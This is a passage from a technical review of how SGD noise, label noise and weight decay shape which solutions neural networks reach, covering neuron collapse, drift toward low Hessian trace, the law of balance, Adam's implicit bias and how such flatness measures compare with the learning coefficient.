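A rough calculation shows how much weight decay could contribute. At learning rate η, weight decay with coefficient γ multiplies each weight by 1 − ηγ at every step. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into later ones, makes the effective rate about ten times as high here. If the average loss exerts no force on a difference between two neurons, weight decay alone shrinks that difference over 100,000 steps by a factor of 1.6 at a learning rate of 0.001, about 150 at 0.01, and more than 10²¹ at 0.1. In the experiment on delayed drops, the extra 30,000 steps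 at 0.1 would shrink it by a factor of about three million.

Weight decay could therefore explain the effects of both the learning rate and a later drop in it. It would also fit the lack of a clear trend with batch size, which does not enter the calculation. The calculation shows that these experiments cannot rule out weight decay as the cause of the collapse. It doesn't show that weight decay was the cause, because in a real network the average loss may push two neurons apart more strongly than weight decay pulls them together.

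The label noise experiments are the strongest evidence that noise plays a role, since the researchers varied label noise while keeping weight decay and the learning rate fixed. But wrong labels also weaken the average signal, so weight decay could overcome it in more neurons. On CIFAR-10, randomly changing 20 percent of the labels reduces the average difference between the target for the true class and the targets for the others by 22 percent. A cleaner control would be to train on the average of the noisy labels, which gives the same average gradient without the added randomness.

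In the teacher-student model, the two causes are almost interchangeable. With weight decay γ, SGD fails to learn any mode with

s < γ + ηζ²/2,

so noise raises the threshold just as additional weight decay would. At η = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, the noise term is 0.0005, the same as the weight decay in the deep networks. Which modes are missing at the end of training therefore cannot reveal the cause.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that the average strength of a mode evolves exactly as in noiseless training with weight decay ηζ²/2. The long-run averages agree, but the early ones do not. While a mode is weak, its average strength grows at the rate 2s + ηζ², whereas the conjectured formula gives 2s − ηζ², the growth rate in a typical run. The average grows faster because a few runs grow unusually fast. We can therefore distinguish noise from weight decay by the variation between runs, but not by the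 typical outcome.

*Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with two ReLU neurons and two tasks, in which weight decay creates near-duplicate neurons and finite batches then preserve them. One neuron is enough for the first task, so training pulls the two toward the same direction. The angle between them shrinks roughly like exp(−γt) with weight decay γ, but only like 1/t without it, so the average gradient can align neurons on its own.

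In the second task, the loss is lower when the neurons point in different directions. Without noise, the neurons separate after a time proportional to the length of the first phase. With SGD, if the first phase was long enough, they usually stay together for a time that grows exponentially with 1/η. This happens because two ReLU neurons at a small angle δ differ in whether they are active on only a fraction δ/π of inputs, and only those inputs push them apart. With δ = 10⁻⁶, SGD needs about three million examples to encounter one such input, and by then weight decay may have made the angle much smaller.

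### Dormant neurons, Adam and transformers

Networks trained on one task often learn the next one more slowly, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dead neurons are a common symptom. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss to frozen neurons, which gradient training cannot revive, and cloned neurons, which it cannot separate. To test whether clones persist, they trained a network, enlarged it by copying its neurons, and continued training. The clones stayed together under both SGD and Adam.

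These experiments show that exact clones persist, not that noise attracts neurons to each other. The results for fully connected networks are even evidence against such attraction. A single step with added Gaussian noise, at 1 percent of the size of the gradient, was enough to start separating the clones. If the invariant set had been attractive, the clones should usually have converged again after so small a displacement. Vision transformers also left the set after a small perturbation but stayed close to it. Joudaki and colleagues note that the stability of these sets needs more study.

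The theory applies only partly to Adam. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) proves that inactive neurons stay inactive in a setting that covers both optimizers. For duplicated neurons to stay identical under Adam, its running averages of their past gradients also have to match. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, show that the leading correction to the loss from SGD's noise and finite step size preserves reflection symmetries, but that a general matrix of learning rates, such as Adam's, would break them. Duplicated neurons can still persist, because Adam gives two neurons the same step sizes if their gradient histories are the same.

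Ramachandran and Sra ran the closest test in a transformer. They trained a small one on modular arithmetic with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and measured pairs of neurons in its feed-forward layers. Their condition for trapping near the invariant set held at 50 to 62 percent of the checkpoints, and the average force pulled the neurons together at 63 to 74 percent. These measurements do not isolate the effect of noise, because weight decay is one of the terms in the condition and, as the researchers observe, also drives neurons to merge.

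Ramachandran and Sra also tracked the effective rank of the weights, which measures how many directions a weight matrix uses to a significant degree. Its variance across training runs peaked at about 4,500, 9,500 and 20,000 passes through the data, shortly before the network began to generalize. They do not claim that this process alone caused the improvement. Effective rank can fall without any two neurons becoming equal, so a drop in it is weaker evidence of collapse than the distances measured in VGG-16 and ResNet-18.

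Nobody appears to have tested a large language model for noise-driven collapse. Chen and colleagues left out transformers for simplicity, although they expect much of their theory to apply to them. Ramachandran and Sra left measurements in large-scale training to future work. Even for smaller networks, *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) describes the dynamics of collapse as "poorly understood", including when a network collapses and which simpler structure it collapses to.

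## Drift along the zero-loss set under label noise

Noise can also affect which solution SGD reaches when no invariant set attracts it. Huang and Deng note that label noise generally keeps SGD moving even at an exact fit. Over many steps, SGD then drifts along the zero-loss set toward solutions with smaller total curvature, tr H.

### How noise across a valley causes a drift along it

The zero-loss set is like the floor of a valley. Let p be the position along the floor and z the distance from it. If the curvature across the valley is h(p), the loss is about ½h(p)z², so the valley is wider where h is smaller.

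Motion across the valley is fast. Label noise pushes z away from zero, and the average gradient pulls it back within about 1/(ηh) steps. The variance of z settles near ησ²/(2B) whatever the curvature, by the earlier calculation for noise whose covariance is proportional to the Hessian.

Motion along the valley is slow. The gradient with respect to p is ½h′(p)z², which is zero on the floor itself. But noise keeps z away from zero, and z² has the same sign on both sides of the floor, so the pushes along the floor add up instead of canceling. Replacing z² with its average gives a mean change in p of

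Δp = −[η²σ²/(4B)] h′(p) per step.

Each direction across the valley contributes such a term, and together they give the gradient of tr H along the floor. SGD therefore behaves as if it were minimizing L + [ησ²/(4B)] tr H. The second term is too weak to move the parameters far from the floor, because L increases away from it, but it can move them along the floor, where L is constant. The drift per step is proportional to η², so covering a fixed distance takes on the order of 1/η² steps.

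In the running example, tr H equals y⁴ on the line x = 0, so label noise moves y toward zero by η²σ²y³/B per step. With σ = 0.1, η = 0.01 and B = 1, y takes about 1.5 million steps to move from 1 to ½ along this line.

### A curve on which λ is constant

Suppose the model is f = uw and the single training example has target 1. The loss ½(uw − 1)² is zero on the curve uw = 1. The gradient of f is (w, u), which is never zero on this curve, so we can use uw − 1 as a coordinate across it. The loss is half the square of that coordinate, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every point of the curve. The trace of the Hessian on the curve is u² + w², which is about 16.06 at (4, 1/4) and 2 at (1, 1).

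For this model, the drift follows directly from the update rule. Let r be the residual in one step, including the label error. The step changes u to u − ηrw and w to w − ηru. Squaring and subtracting gives

new (u² − w²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (u² − w²).

The terms linear in r cancel, so a small step brings u² and w² closer together whatever the sign of the label error. Close to the curve, r² averages about σ²/B, so their difference shrinks by a fraction of about η²σ²/B per step. On the curve, (tr H)² = (u² − w²)² + 4, so the trace also falls, reaching its minimum of 2 when u = w.

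The table shows the predicted course for a start at (4, 1/4) with σ = 0.1, η = 0.01 and batches of one.

| Steps | u² − w² | tr H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| 1 million | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 2 million | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 million | 0.7 | 2.1 |

By comparison, returning to the curve after a small push takes about 6 steps near (4, 1/4) and 50 near (1, 1).

A Bayesian posterior with a flat prior doesn't concentrate at any one point on the curve. Integrating exp(−n(uw − 1)²/2) over w gives a weight proportional to 1/|u| for any n, so values of u between 1 and 2 get as much weight as values between 2 and 4. More data concentrate the posterior around the curve but don't change how it is distributed along the curve. Label noise drives SGD to the balanced point (1, 1), even though λ is the same everywhere on the curve.

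The choice of coordinates determines which point counts as balanced. If we write u = 4a and run SGD on a and w, the trace becomes u² + 16w², and the drift ends at u = 2, w = 1/2. The learning coefficient is still 1/2 at every point.

### The law of balance

Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove what they call the law of balance for every loss with a rescaling symmetry between two groups of weights, u and w. This symmetry means that multiplying one group and dividing the other by the same positive factor leaves the loss unchanged. The incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU neuron have this symmetry, as do the key and query matrices in a transformer's attention layers.

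The reason is nearly the same as for uw. Let g_u and g_w be the batch gradients with respect to the two groups. Differentiating the loss with respect to the rescaling factor gives u·g_u = w·g_w on every batch. The first-order terms therefore cancel again, and one SGD step changes ‖u‖² − ‖w‖² by exactly

η²(‖g_u‖² − ‖g_w‖²).

If the gradients for u are larger, u grows relative to w. By the symmetry, a larger u and a smaller w mean smaller gradients for u and larger ones for w, so the difference in gradient size shrinks. In continuous time, only gradient noise contributes, and training moves toward a point where u and w have equal total noise variance. When u and w are single numbers, |u² − w²| decays at a rate of η/B times the variance of the derivative of the loss with respect to uw.

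This law requires some gradient noise, but not label noise or an exact fit. Without noise, gradient descent with very small steps keeps ‖u‖² − ‖w‖² constant. With isotropic noise, this difference wanders without limit. Ziyin and colleagues saw all three behaviors in simulations of a model with output uwx. When they trained a two-layer ReLU network on noisy data, the norms of its two layers became approximately equal, and the noise terms in the law came into balance. Weight decay adds to the decay rate, so here too one cannot tell from the outcome of training whether gradient noise or weight decay caused it.

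Rescaling is a smooth, invertible change of parameters that leaves the loss unchanged. In any network with this symmetry, all points connected by rescaling therefore have the same learning coefficient λ and the same multiplicity. When the law of balance selects one of these points, the learning coefficient has no bearing on which one.

When the model fits the data exactly, the gradient noise caused by label noise has covariance proportional to H, so balancing the noise also minimizes tr H along the rescaling direction. Noise whose covariance is not proportional to H can favor sharper solutions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) concludes that SGD tends toward the minima where the gradient fluctuates least, and that any bias toward a certain sharpness follows from this.

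A model with two outputs, aw and bw, illustrates the difference. Let the targets be 1 and 3 and the loss half the sum of the squared errors. Every exact fit has b = 3a, and tr H = a² + b² + 2w² is at least 8.9. If label noise affects only the first output, the noise variances for the two layers are proportional to w² and a². These variances are equal at a = w = 1, where tr H is 12. SGD that starts at the flattest exact fit would drift to this sharper one.

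### What the theorems assume and prove

*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) proved the first general theorem on the drift. The theorem assumes squared loss, bounded label errors of constant variance, and a model with bounded derivatives up to third order. Under these assumptions, an exact fit attracts SGD if and only if it is a local minimum, among exact fits, of the average of ‖∇fᵢ‖², which equals tr H there. The analysis is local and covers about η^(−1.6) steps. Over those steps the trace falls by an amount of order η^0.4, which vanishes as the learning rate η goes to zero.

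In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) follow the drift over larger distances. Their theorem requires three conditions.

- The model's outputs and their first two derivatives change at a bounded rate as the parameters change.
- The learning rate stays a fixed fraction below 2 divided by an upper bound on the curvature at exact fits.
- Near an exact fit, L ≤ μ‖∇L‖^(1+δ) for some positive μ and some δ between 0 and 1/2.

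The last condition limits how flat the loss can be near its minima, but it is fairly weak, since every analytic loss on a closed, bounded region satisfies it for some δ. For example, L = x⁴ satisfies it with δ = 1/3. The theorem therefore does not require a smooth zero-loss set.

Damian and colleagues prove that, if SGD starts close to an exact fit and ησ²/B is small enough, it will very probably come near a stationary point of L + (ησ²/B)R, where

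R = −[1/(2η)] tr log(I − ηH/2).

The number of steps is at most polynomial in the inverse of the desired accuracy. However, a stationary point need not be a minimum, and the theorem guarantees only that SGD comes near it at some time, not that it stays there. Flatter minima also have a smaller δ, for which the theorem requires weaker noise.

For small η, R is close to ¼ tr H. At larger learning rates, it penalizes high curvatures more heavily. A direction with ηh = 1 contributes 39 percent more to R than to ¼ tr H, and the contribution tends to infinity as ηh approaches 2. The same correction applies to the uw example. Because uw fluctuates around 1, the average of r² is about σ²/B divided by 1 − ηh/2, where h = u² + w², rather than exactly σ²/B. This speeds up the drift by about 9 percent at (4, 1/4) with η = 0.01. The table above includes this correction.

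*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, by Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora, gives the most complete description of the drift, but under stronger assumptions. The minimizers must form a smooth manifold, and at every point on it the Hessian's rank must equal the number of directions perpendicular to the manifold. Gradient descent with very small steps must also reach the manifold from any point close enough to it. The central idea is to replace SGD's position with the point on the manifold that noiseless descent would reach from there. This removes the fast motion perpendicular to the manifold and leaves only the slow motion along it.

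The theorem covers any shape of noise. As η goes to zero, SGD's position after T/η² steps converges in distribution to that of a process on the manifold at time T. In general this process is random, but for label noise it becomes the deterministic flow

dθ/dT = −[σ²/(4B)] × (gradient of tr H along the manifold).

It matches the two-step derivation above. The result holds in the limit as the learning rate goes to zero, so it does not bound the error at a fixed η.

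The assumption of constant rank also fixes the learning coefficient λ at k/2, with m = 1, at every point. The theorem therefore describes selection among solutions with the same λ and excludes the singular points where λ could be lower.

### Isotropic noise and the log-determinant

Isotropic noise of variance s² also causes a drift, but toward a different kind of flatness. A steeper valley now confines the parameters more tightly, so the variance of z is about ηs²/(2h) instead of being independent of h. Putting this into the gradient ½h′z² gives a mean change of

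Δp = −(η²s²/4) h′/h per step,

and h′/h is the derivative of log h. With several directions across the valley, the drift lowers the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero curvatures, which is the log-determinant of H restricted to those directions. Isotropic noise also acts along the floor, so a random motion accompanies the drift.

The corollary on isotropic noise in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* has a factor of ½ where this calculation has ¼. The paper's own general theorem implies ¼, and a comparison with the Gibbs distribution confirms it. The Gibbs weight of a stretch of the valley floor is proportional to the valley's width there, which varies as h^(−1/2). Drift and random motion together produce this weighting only if the factor is ¼.

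A solution can be flatter than another by trace but sharper by log-determinant. Suppose one solution has curvatures 10 and 0.1, and another has 2 and 2. The traces are 10.1 and 4, so label noise favors the second. The determinants, which are the products of the curvatures, are 1 and 4, so isotropic noise favors the first.

Suppose we now measure the first coordinate in units a tenth as large, which lowers its curvature by a factor of 100. The traces become 0.2 and 2.02, so label noise now favors the first solution. Both products of curvatures fall by the same factor, so the log-determinant ranks the two solutions as before. The ranking is preserved because the rescaling affects only directions across the valley. In the uw example, rescaling u also changes distances along the curve, so the minima of the log-determinant and the trace both move.

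Half the log-determinant of H, but not the trace, also appears in the Bayesian free energy of a region around a nondegenerate minimum, in the remainder that stays bounded as n grows. In the uw example, isotropic noise also causes a drift toward (1, 1), but random motion along the curve keeps runs from settling, which is consistent with the posterior's even spread over log u.

### What a small trace buys

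A lower trace means the network's outputs on the training data change less when the parameters change slightly. In several models, this favors solutions that are simple in a useful sense.

One example is linear regression in which each coefficient has the form u² − v² and SGD trains u and v. With inputs of ±1, the trace is proportional to the sum of all the u² + v². For a given coefficient, u² + v² is smallest when either u or v is zero, and it then equals the coefficient's absolute value. Minimizing the trace therefore minimizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, a standard way to find solutions with few nonzero coefficients. If only q of the d true coefficients are nonzero, Li, Wang and Arora prove that SGD with label noise recovers them from on the order of q log d examples. Gradient descent from a large starting point needs on the order of d examples.

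Low trace plays a similar role in matrix factorization, where the network is a product of weight matrices and the training data are linear measurements of an unknown matrix. In *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023) prove that the exact fit with the smallest trace approximately minimizes the sum of the product's singular values, which tends to be small for low-rank matrices. The result holds for two or more weight matrices, provided that the measurements approximately preserve the size of low-rank matrices. On the order of rd random measurements are then enough to approximately recover a d × d matrix of rank r.

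In experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues, the unknown matrix was 60 by 60 with rank 3. They trained networks with 2, 3, 5 and 10 layers on 600 random measurements of its 3,600 entries, using label noise of variance 1, batches of 50 and a learning rate of 0.01. With label noise, the trace and the sum of singular values fell together, the sum reached its smallest possible value, and test loss dropped sharply. SGD without label noise found exact fits with much larger test loss. For comparison, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared entries would have an expected test loss of 83 percent of the true matrix's sum of squared entries.

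The benefit depends on the data. For a single measurement with the identity matrix and a symmetric target, the minimum trace for a given product matrix is proportional to the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2 − 2/D, where D is the number of layers. As D grows, this approaches the sum of squared singular values, which does not favor low rank.

Blanc and colleagues ran a related experiment with a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 and 2,500 measurements. Training error quickly reached zero with and without label noise. Test error then stayed high without label noise but fell to zero with it, over a time proportional to 1/η². They also fitted curves to 12 points with two-layer ReLU networks. In one comparison, the fitted curve was about 5.2 long without label noise and 4.3 with it, and most of the shortening came long after the network had fitted the points.

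The drift can also produce duplicated neurons. In *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024) study two-layer networks whose output is the sum of φ(θⱼ·x) over neurons j, with all outgoing weights fixed at 1. Their result requires the training inputs to be linearly independent. It also requires φ to have positive first and third derivatives, as φ(z) = z³ + z does, and to satisfy a further condition relating its derivatives. Under these conditions, SGD with label noise and a small enough learning rate reaches an exact fit with the lowest possible Hessian trace, where all neurons respond identically to each training example.

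On the zero-loss set, the trace is proportional to the sum of φ′(θⱼ·xᵢ)² over all neurons and examples. At a stationary point, the gradient of the trace must be a combination of the gradients of the network's outputs. Comparing coefficients shows that, for each example i, φ″(θⱼ·xᵢ) is the same for every neuron j. Since φ″ is strictly increasing, θⱼ·xᵢ must also be the same for every neuron.

In a simulation with ten neurons and three examples in three dimensions, the matrix of neuron responses approached rank one, as predicted. With 30 neurons and 15 examples in ten dimensions, where the theorem does not apply, the neurons gathered into a few clusters.

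Merging these neurons simplifies the network but does not change the learning coefficient λ of the training loss. Under the theorem's assumptions, the output gradients on the n examples are linearly independent at every exact fit, so the loss is a sum of n squares in suitable coordinates and λ = n/2 everywhere on the zero-loss set. The learning coefficient of the population loss could still differ between the merged network and the others.

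Most of these results concern regression in small models. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) shows that label noise can move a two-layer linear network out of the lazy regime, in which its weights barely change, into one where it learns features. The paper leaves nonlinear activations and classification to future work.

### A different regularizer for Adam

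Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Under label noise at exact fit, this average for parameter j is proportional to Hⱼⱼ, the jth diagonal entry of the Hessian, so the parameter's effective learning rate is proportional to 1/√Hⱼⱼ. The drift then contains ∇Hⱼⱼ/√Hⱼⱼ in place of ∇Hⱼⱼ. This new term is twice the gradient of √Hⱼⱼ, so Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries instead of the trace.

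Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) prove this in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* for a smooth zero-loss manifold on which the Hessian has constant rank. They let the running average of squared gradients change at a rate proportional to η², so that it evolves as slowly as the drift. The theory does not cover weight decay, so it does not apply to AdamW. In the uw example, the new regularizer is |u| + |w|, which is also smallest at the balanced point.

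In sparse regression, the change favors even sparser solutions because it replaces the sum of the coefficients' absolute values with the sum of the square roots of those values. Li, Wen and Lyu tested this with 10,000 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero. Adam's test loss dropped suddenly toward zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually as the training set grew. But variants with a regularizer much closer to the trace showed the same sudden drop, so the form of the regularizer may not fully explain it.

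In matrix factorization with networks of two and five layers, Adam reached a smaller sum of square roots than SGD but a larger trace and a higher test loss. Rotating the coordinates changes the sum of square roots but not the trace. Adam's implicit bias therefore depends even more on the choice of coordinates than SGD's, which makes it a poorer match for λ.

### Why minibatch noise usually gives no drift

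The drift requires noise that persists when the model fits the data exactly, but minibatch noise vanishes there. One example is the model uwx with Gaussian inputs x and target x, started near (u, w) = (4, 1/4) with uw = 1.1. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of one, SGD reduces u² − w² by only about 0.001 percent before it stops moving. With label noise, the same model would continue to the balanced point.

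Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, compare the time scales for different kinds of noise. They assume a smooth zero-loss set on which the Hessian has constant rank and its nonzero eigenvalues stay above a fixed positive value. Some kinds of noise change the average loss. For example, adding random errors of variance s² to the parameters before computing each gradient changes the average loss from L to about L + ½s² tr H. The parameters then drift along the zero-loss set within about 1/(ηs²) steps. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also acts on this faster time scale.

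Label noise changes the average loss only by a constant. Shalova and colleagues call such noise degenerate, a term unrelated to degenerate points of the loss. They prove that its effect appears only after about 1/(η²σ²) steps. At η = 0.01 and a noise variance of 0.01, this is a million steps, compared with 10,000 for nondegenerate noise. They also prove that the limit for label noise is again a descent on tr H. For a version of minibatch noise, which is also degenerate, they find no movement on either time scale, and adding it to dropout or label noise does not change the regularizer.

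These results hold in the limit of small learning rates. In the matrix factorization experiments of Gatmiry and colleagues, SGD without label noise had a few large spikes in training loss after the loss had fallen to 10⁻¹². The trace and the test loss were lower after each spike. The researchers have no complete explanation, but an instability at a finite learning rate could move SGD to a flatter solution without any steady drift.

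Minibatch noise can also cause a drift when the model cannot fit all the data. Blanc and colleagues note that training with label noise of ±δ is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains each example twice, once with target y + δ and once with y − δ. No model can fit both copies, so the noise never vanishes. They hope that a similar result holds for any dataset that is hard enough to fit. But real residuals differ from one example to another, so the noise covariance need not be proportional to H. The drift can then increase the trace, as it does in the model with two outputs.

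## What the Hessian trace misses about degeneracy

Label noise moves SGD along the zero-loss set toward a smaller Hessian trace, but a smaller trace does not imply a lower learning coefficient λ. The losses x⁴ and x⁶ both have trace 0 at their minimum, although λ is 1/4 for x⁴ and 1/6 for x⁶. For the loss ½hx² with h > 0, rescaling x changes the trace, which is h, but leaves λ at 1/2.

### A reversal

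The trace and λ can also rank two regions in opposite orders. Consider two unit cubes in the parameter space of a three-parameter model. The prior density is the same throughout both cubes, and the loss is zero at the center of each.

- In region A, the loss has curvature 0.01 in all three directions. The trace is 0.03 and λ = 3/2.
- In region B, the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and is exactly flat in the other two. The trace is 1 and λ = 1/2.

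Integrating exp(−nL) over each cube gives posterior weights of about

(2π/(0.01n))^(3/2) for A and (2π/n)^(1/2) for B.

The trace favors A at every n, but the two weights are equal at n = 2,000π, or about 6,300 examples. Above that, B's weight is n/6,300 times A's, or about 16 times at n = 100,000. With 1,000 examples, A's weight is about four times B's.

Low curvature helps A because it increases the constant c in the volume law, and for small n this matters more than the difference in λ. If A's three curvatures were 0.001 instead of 0.01, B would overtake it only at about 199,000 examples. The trace can therefore agree with the free energy on a dataset of realistic size, even where λ ranks A and B in the opposite order.

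In trained networks, the LLC and the Hessian trace can also move in different directions. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) compares them in a small transformer that learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. Both the LLC estimate and the trace rose at first, but at about 20,000 steps the trace began to fall while the LLC estimate kept rising. Later both fell, until the trace began rising again at about 120,000 steps. The paper attributes the difference to the largest eigenvalues dominating the trace, while finer degrees of degeneracy dominate the LLC. The Hessian statistics also showed only one of the four boundaries between training stages, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had used the LLC to find those boundaries.

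### Counting curved directions

The rank of the Hessian, the number of directions with nonzero curvature, corresponds more closely to λ than the trace does. It is 3 in region A and 1 in region B, twice λ in both cases. Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates also leave the rank at a critical point unchanged. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* measures effective dimension by the rank at local minimizers of the expected loss on new data.

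But the rank determines λ only within limits. At a local minimum with d parameters and Hessian rank r, suitable coordinates turn the loss into a sum of r squares plus a remainder in the other d − r coordinates. The remainder has no quadratic terms. It has no cubic terms either, since these would make it negative on one side of the minimum. It is therefore at most of fourth order, and the sum rule gives

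r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

For a network with a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 1,000, λ could be anywhere from 500 to 250,250. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues that when λ differs from half the rank, λ is the correct measure of how freely the parameters can change.

The rank is also hard to measure, because a trained network has many eigenvalues that are small but perhaps not zero. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) calls the rank more principled than the trace because of the lower bound on λ. But its estimates of the rank took more computation, depended more on settings and tracked the network's development less well than the trace did. The researchers consider the comparison inconclusive, since their method may not have measured the rank accurately.

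A soft rank avoids a sharp cutoff between zero and nonzero. One common form sums h/(h + c) over all curvatures h, with a constant c. A direction counts almost fully if h is much larger than c, and hardly at all if much smaller. With c = 0.001, the soft rank is 2.7 in region A and 1.0 in region B, so B is simpler. With c = 0.1, the values are 0.27 and 0.91, so A is simpler. The order changes at c ≈ 0.02. Lowering c thus has a similar effect to adding data in the posterior.

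Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, connect a soft rank of the Hessian to the gap between training and test loss. They observe that networks can generalize well whatever the Hessian's trace or largest curvature. They show that the soft rank captures the expected gap for calibrated networks, whose stated confidence matches their accuracy, when there is plenty of data and the network's errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the first two derivatives of its output. Like the ordinary rank, the soft rank is zero at the minima of both x⁴ and x⁶.

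### Flatness beyond second derivatives

*On the geometry of flat minima* (Josz, 2025) defines flatness in a way that covers higher orders. One point is flatter than another if the largest change in loss within a ball of radius r around it is smaller for every sufficiently small r. By this definition, the minimum of x⁶ is flatter than that of x⁴. The definition also applies to ReLU networks at points where the Hessian does not exist.

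Josz's main example is the loss

L = x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴,

which is zero along the line x₂ = 0. The Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0 everywhere on that line, so neither its trace nor its rank distinguishes the minima. The largest change in loss within radius r is about r² + x₁²r⁴, which makes the origin the unique flattest minimum. But λ doesn't single out the origin. The loss equals x₂² times the factor 1 + x₁²x₂², which is close to 1 near the line, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every minimum.

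Josz's definition measures the steepest direction, while λ measures volume. Region A is flatter than region B under Josz's definition, as it is under the trace. In the running example, the line y = 0 is flatter than the line x = 0 under this definition, which agrees with λ. But the origin is also flatter than the rest of y = 0, even though λ is 1/4 and m is 1 all along that line.

*Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) points out that different measures of sharpness can contradict each other even in simple models. For instance, let a product XY of two 2 × 2 matrices fit a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, with half the sum of squared errors as the loss. One family of exact fits is X = diag(2, t), Y = diag(2, 1/t). By Josz's result, all fits with t between ½ and 2 are equally flat, with largest curvature 8. The Hessian trace rises from 20 at t = 1 to 24.5 at t = 2, so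 label noise would push SGD toward t = 1. The learning coefficient is 2 at every exact fit.

Noise can respond to higher derivatives when the trace is constant, but only very slowly. In Josz's main example, suppose that label noise keeps x₂ fluctuating with variance V. The gradient along x₁ is 2x₁x₂⁴, and x₂⁴ averages 3V², so each step moves x₁ toward zero by an average of 6ηV²x₁. One can obtain this loss from a model with outputs √2·x₂ and √2·x₁x₂², both with target 0 and independent label noise. Then V ≈ ησ²/(2B), and the drift is

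Δx₁ = −(3/2)η³σ⁴x₁/B² per step.

With σ = 0.1, η = 0.01 and batches of one, x₁ halves in about 4.6 billion steps. The drift is toward the point that is flattest by Josz's definition, although λ is the same everywhere on the line. Josz reports that gradient descent without noise also converges to the origin if its step lengths shrink slowly enough.

### Label noise and powers of one weight

At a point where the trace is zero, noise can still depend on how quickly the loss rises nearby. Consider a model with one weight w and output wᵏ, with target 0 and label noise. The loss is ½w²ᵏ, so λ = 1/(2k). One step changes w by

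Δw = −ηk w^(2k−1) + ηk w^(k−1) ε,

where ε is the average label error in the batch.

For k = 1, the noise has constant strength and w keeps fluctuating around zero, as x does near the line x = 0 in the running example. The spread of w is about 0.007 for the values used above.

For k = 2, the noise is proportional to the weight w, which collapses exponentially toward zero, as y does near the point (1, 0) in the running example.

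For k = 3, the noise is proportional to w². Each step multiplies w by 1 + a, where a = 3ηwε, and so multiplies 1/w² by about 1 − 2a + 3a². The mean of a is zero, so 1/w² grows by an average of 3a²/w² per step. The weight cancels from this expression, which leaves a constant:

average increase in 1/w² = 27η²σ²/B per step.

After t steps, w is therefore of order t^(−1/2). The average gradient adds to the growth of 1/w², but matters little once w is small. This rate describes typical runs, not just the average, because in continuous time and without the gradient term, 1/w behaves like the distance from the origin in a three-dimensional random walk, which typically grows like √t. Both terms in the one-dimensional condition for collapse are zero at k = 3, so higher derivatives determine whether collapse occurs.

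| Output | λ at w = 0 | Gradient descent without noise | With label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1/2 | exponential approach | fluctuates around zero |
| w² | 1/4 | w ~ t^(−1/2) | exponential approach |
| w³ | 1/6 | w ~ t^(−1/4) | w ~ t^(−1/2) |
| w⁴ | 1/8 | w ~ t^(−1/6) | w ~ t^(−1/4) |

The same change of variables gives w ~ t^(−1/(2k−4)) for every k above 2. For every k ≥ 2, label noise speeds up the approach to zero compared with gradient descent, but the approach slows as k increases. With σ = 0.1, η = 0.01 and batches of one, a typical run takes about a million steps to go from w = 0.01 to w = 0.001 when k = 2, and on the order of 37 billion when k = 3.

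So the noise responds to differences in k that the trace misses, since the trace is zero for every k above 1. Its response is nearly the reverse of the free energy's. A larger k lowers λ and puts more posterior weight near w = 0, but it also weakens the noise there and slows the approach. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* likewise describes SGD noise as slowing down along degenerate directions. It also cites a 2023 result by Wang and Jacot that, in deep linear networks, Langevin noise can cause jumps from lower-rank to higher-rank weights but SGD's noise cannot.

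### Label noise on the running example

The output of the model xy² is linear in x for fixed y, as with k = 1, and quadratic in y for fixed x, as with k = 2.

On the line x = 0, the trace drift of η²σ²y³/B per step moves y toward zero. After t steps from a starting value y₀,

1/y² = 1/y₀² + 2η²σ²t/B,

so y also falls like t^(−1/2). With the usual values, going from y = 1 to 0.1 takes about 50 million steps, and going to 0.01 would take 5 billion. The drift leads toward the more degenerate origin but fades on the way. Isotropic noise would instead push harder as y shrinks, and Larsson derives a candidate limit for such noise that is strongly biased toward more singular points.

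This calculation assumes that x fluctuates quickly while y hardly moves. Noise brings x to its typical spread in about 1/(ηy⁴) steps, while y takes about B/(η²σ²y²) steps to change appreciably.

| y | Steps for x to settle | Steps for y to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 0.01 | 10 billion | 10 billion |

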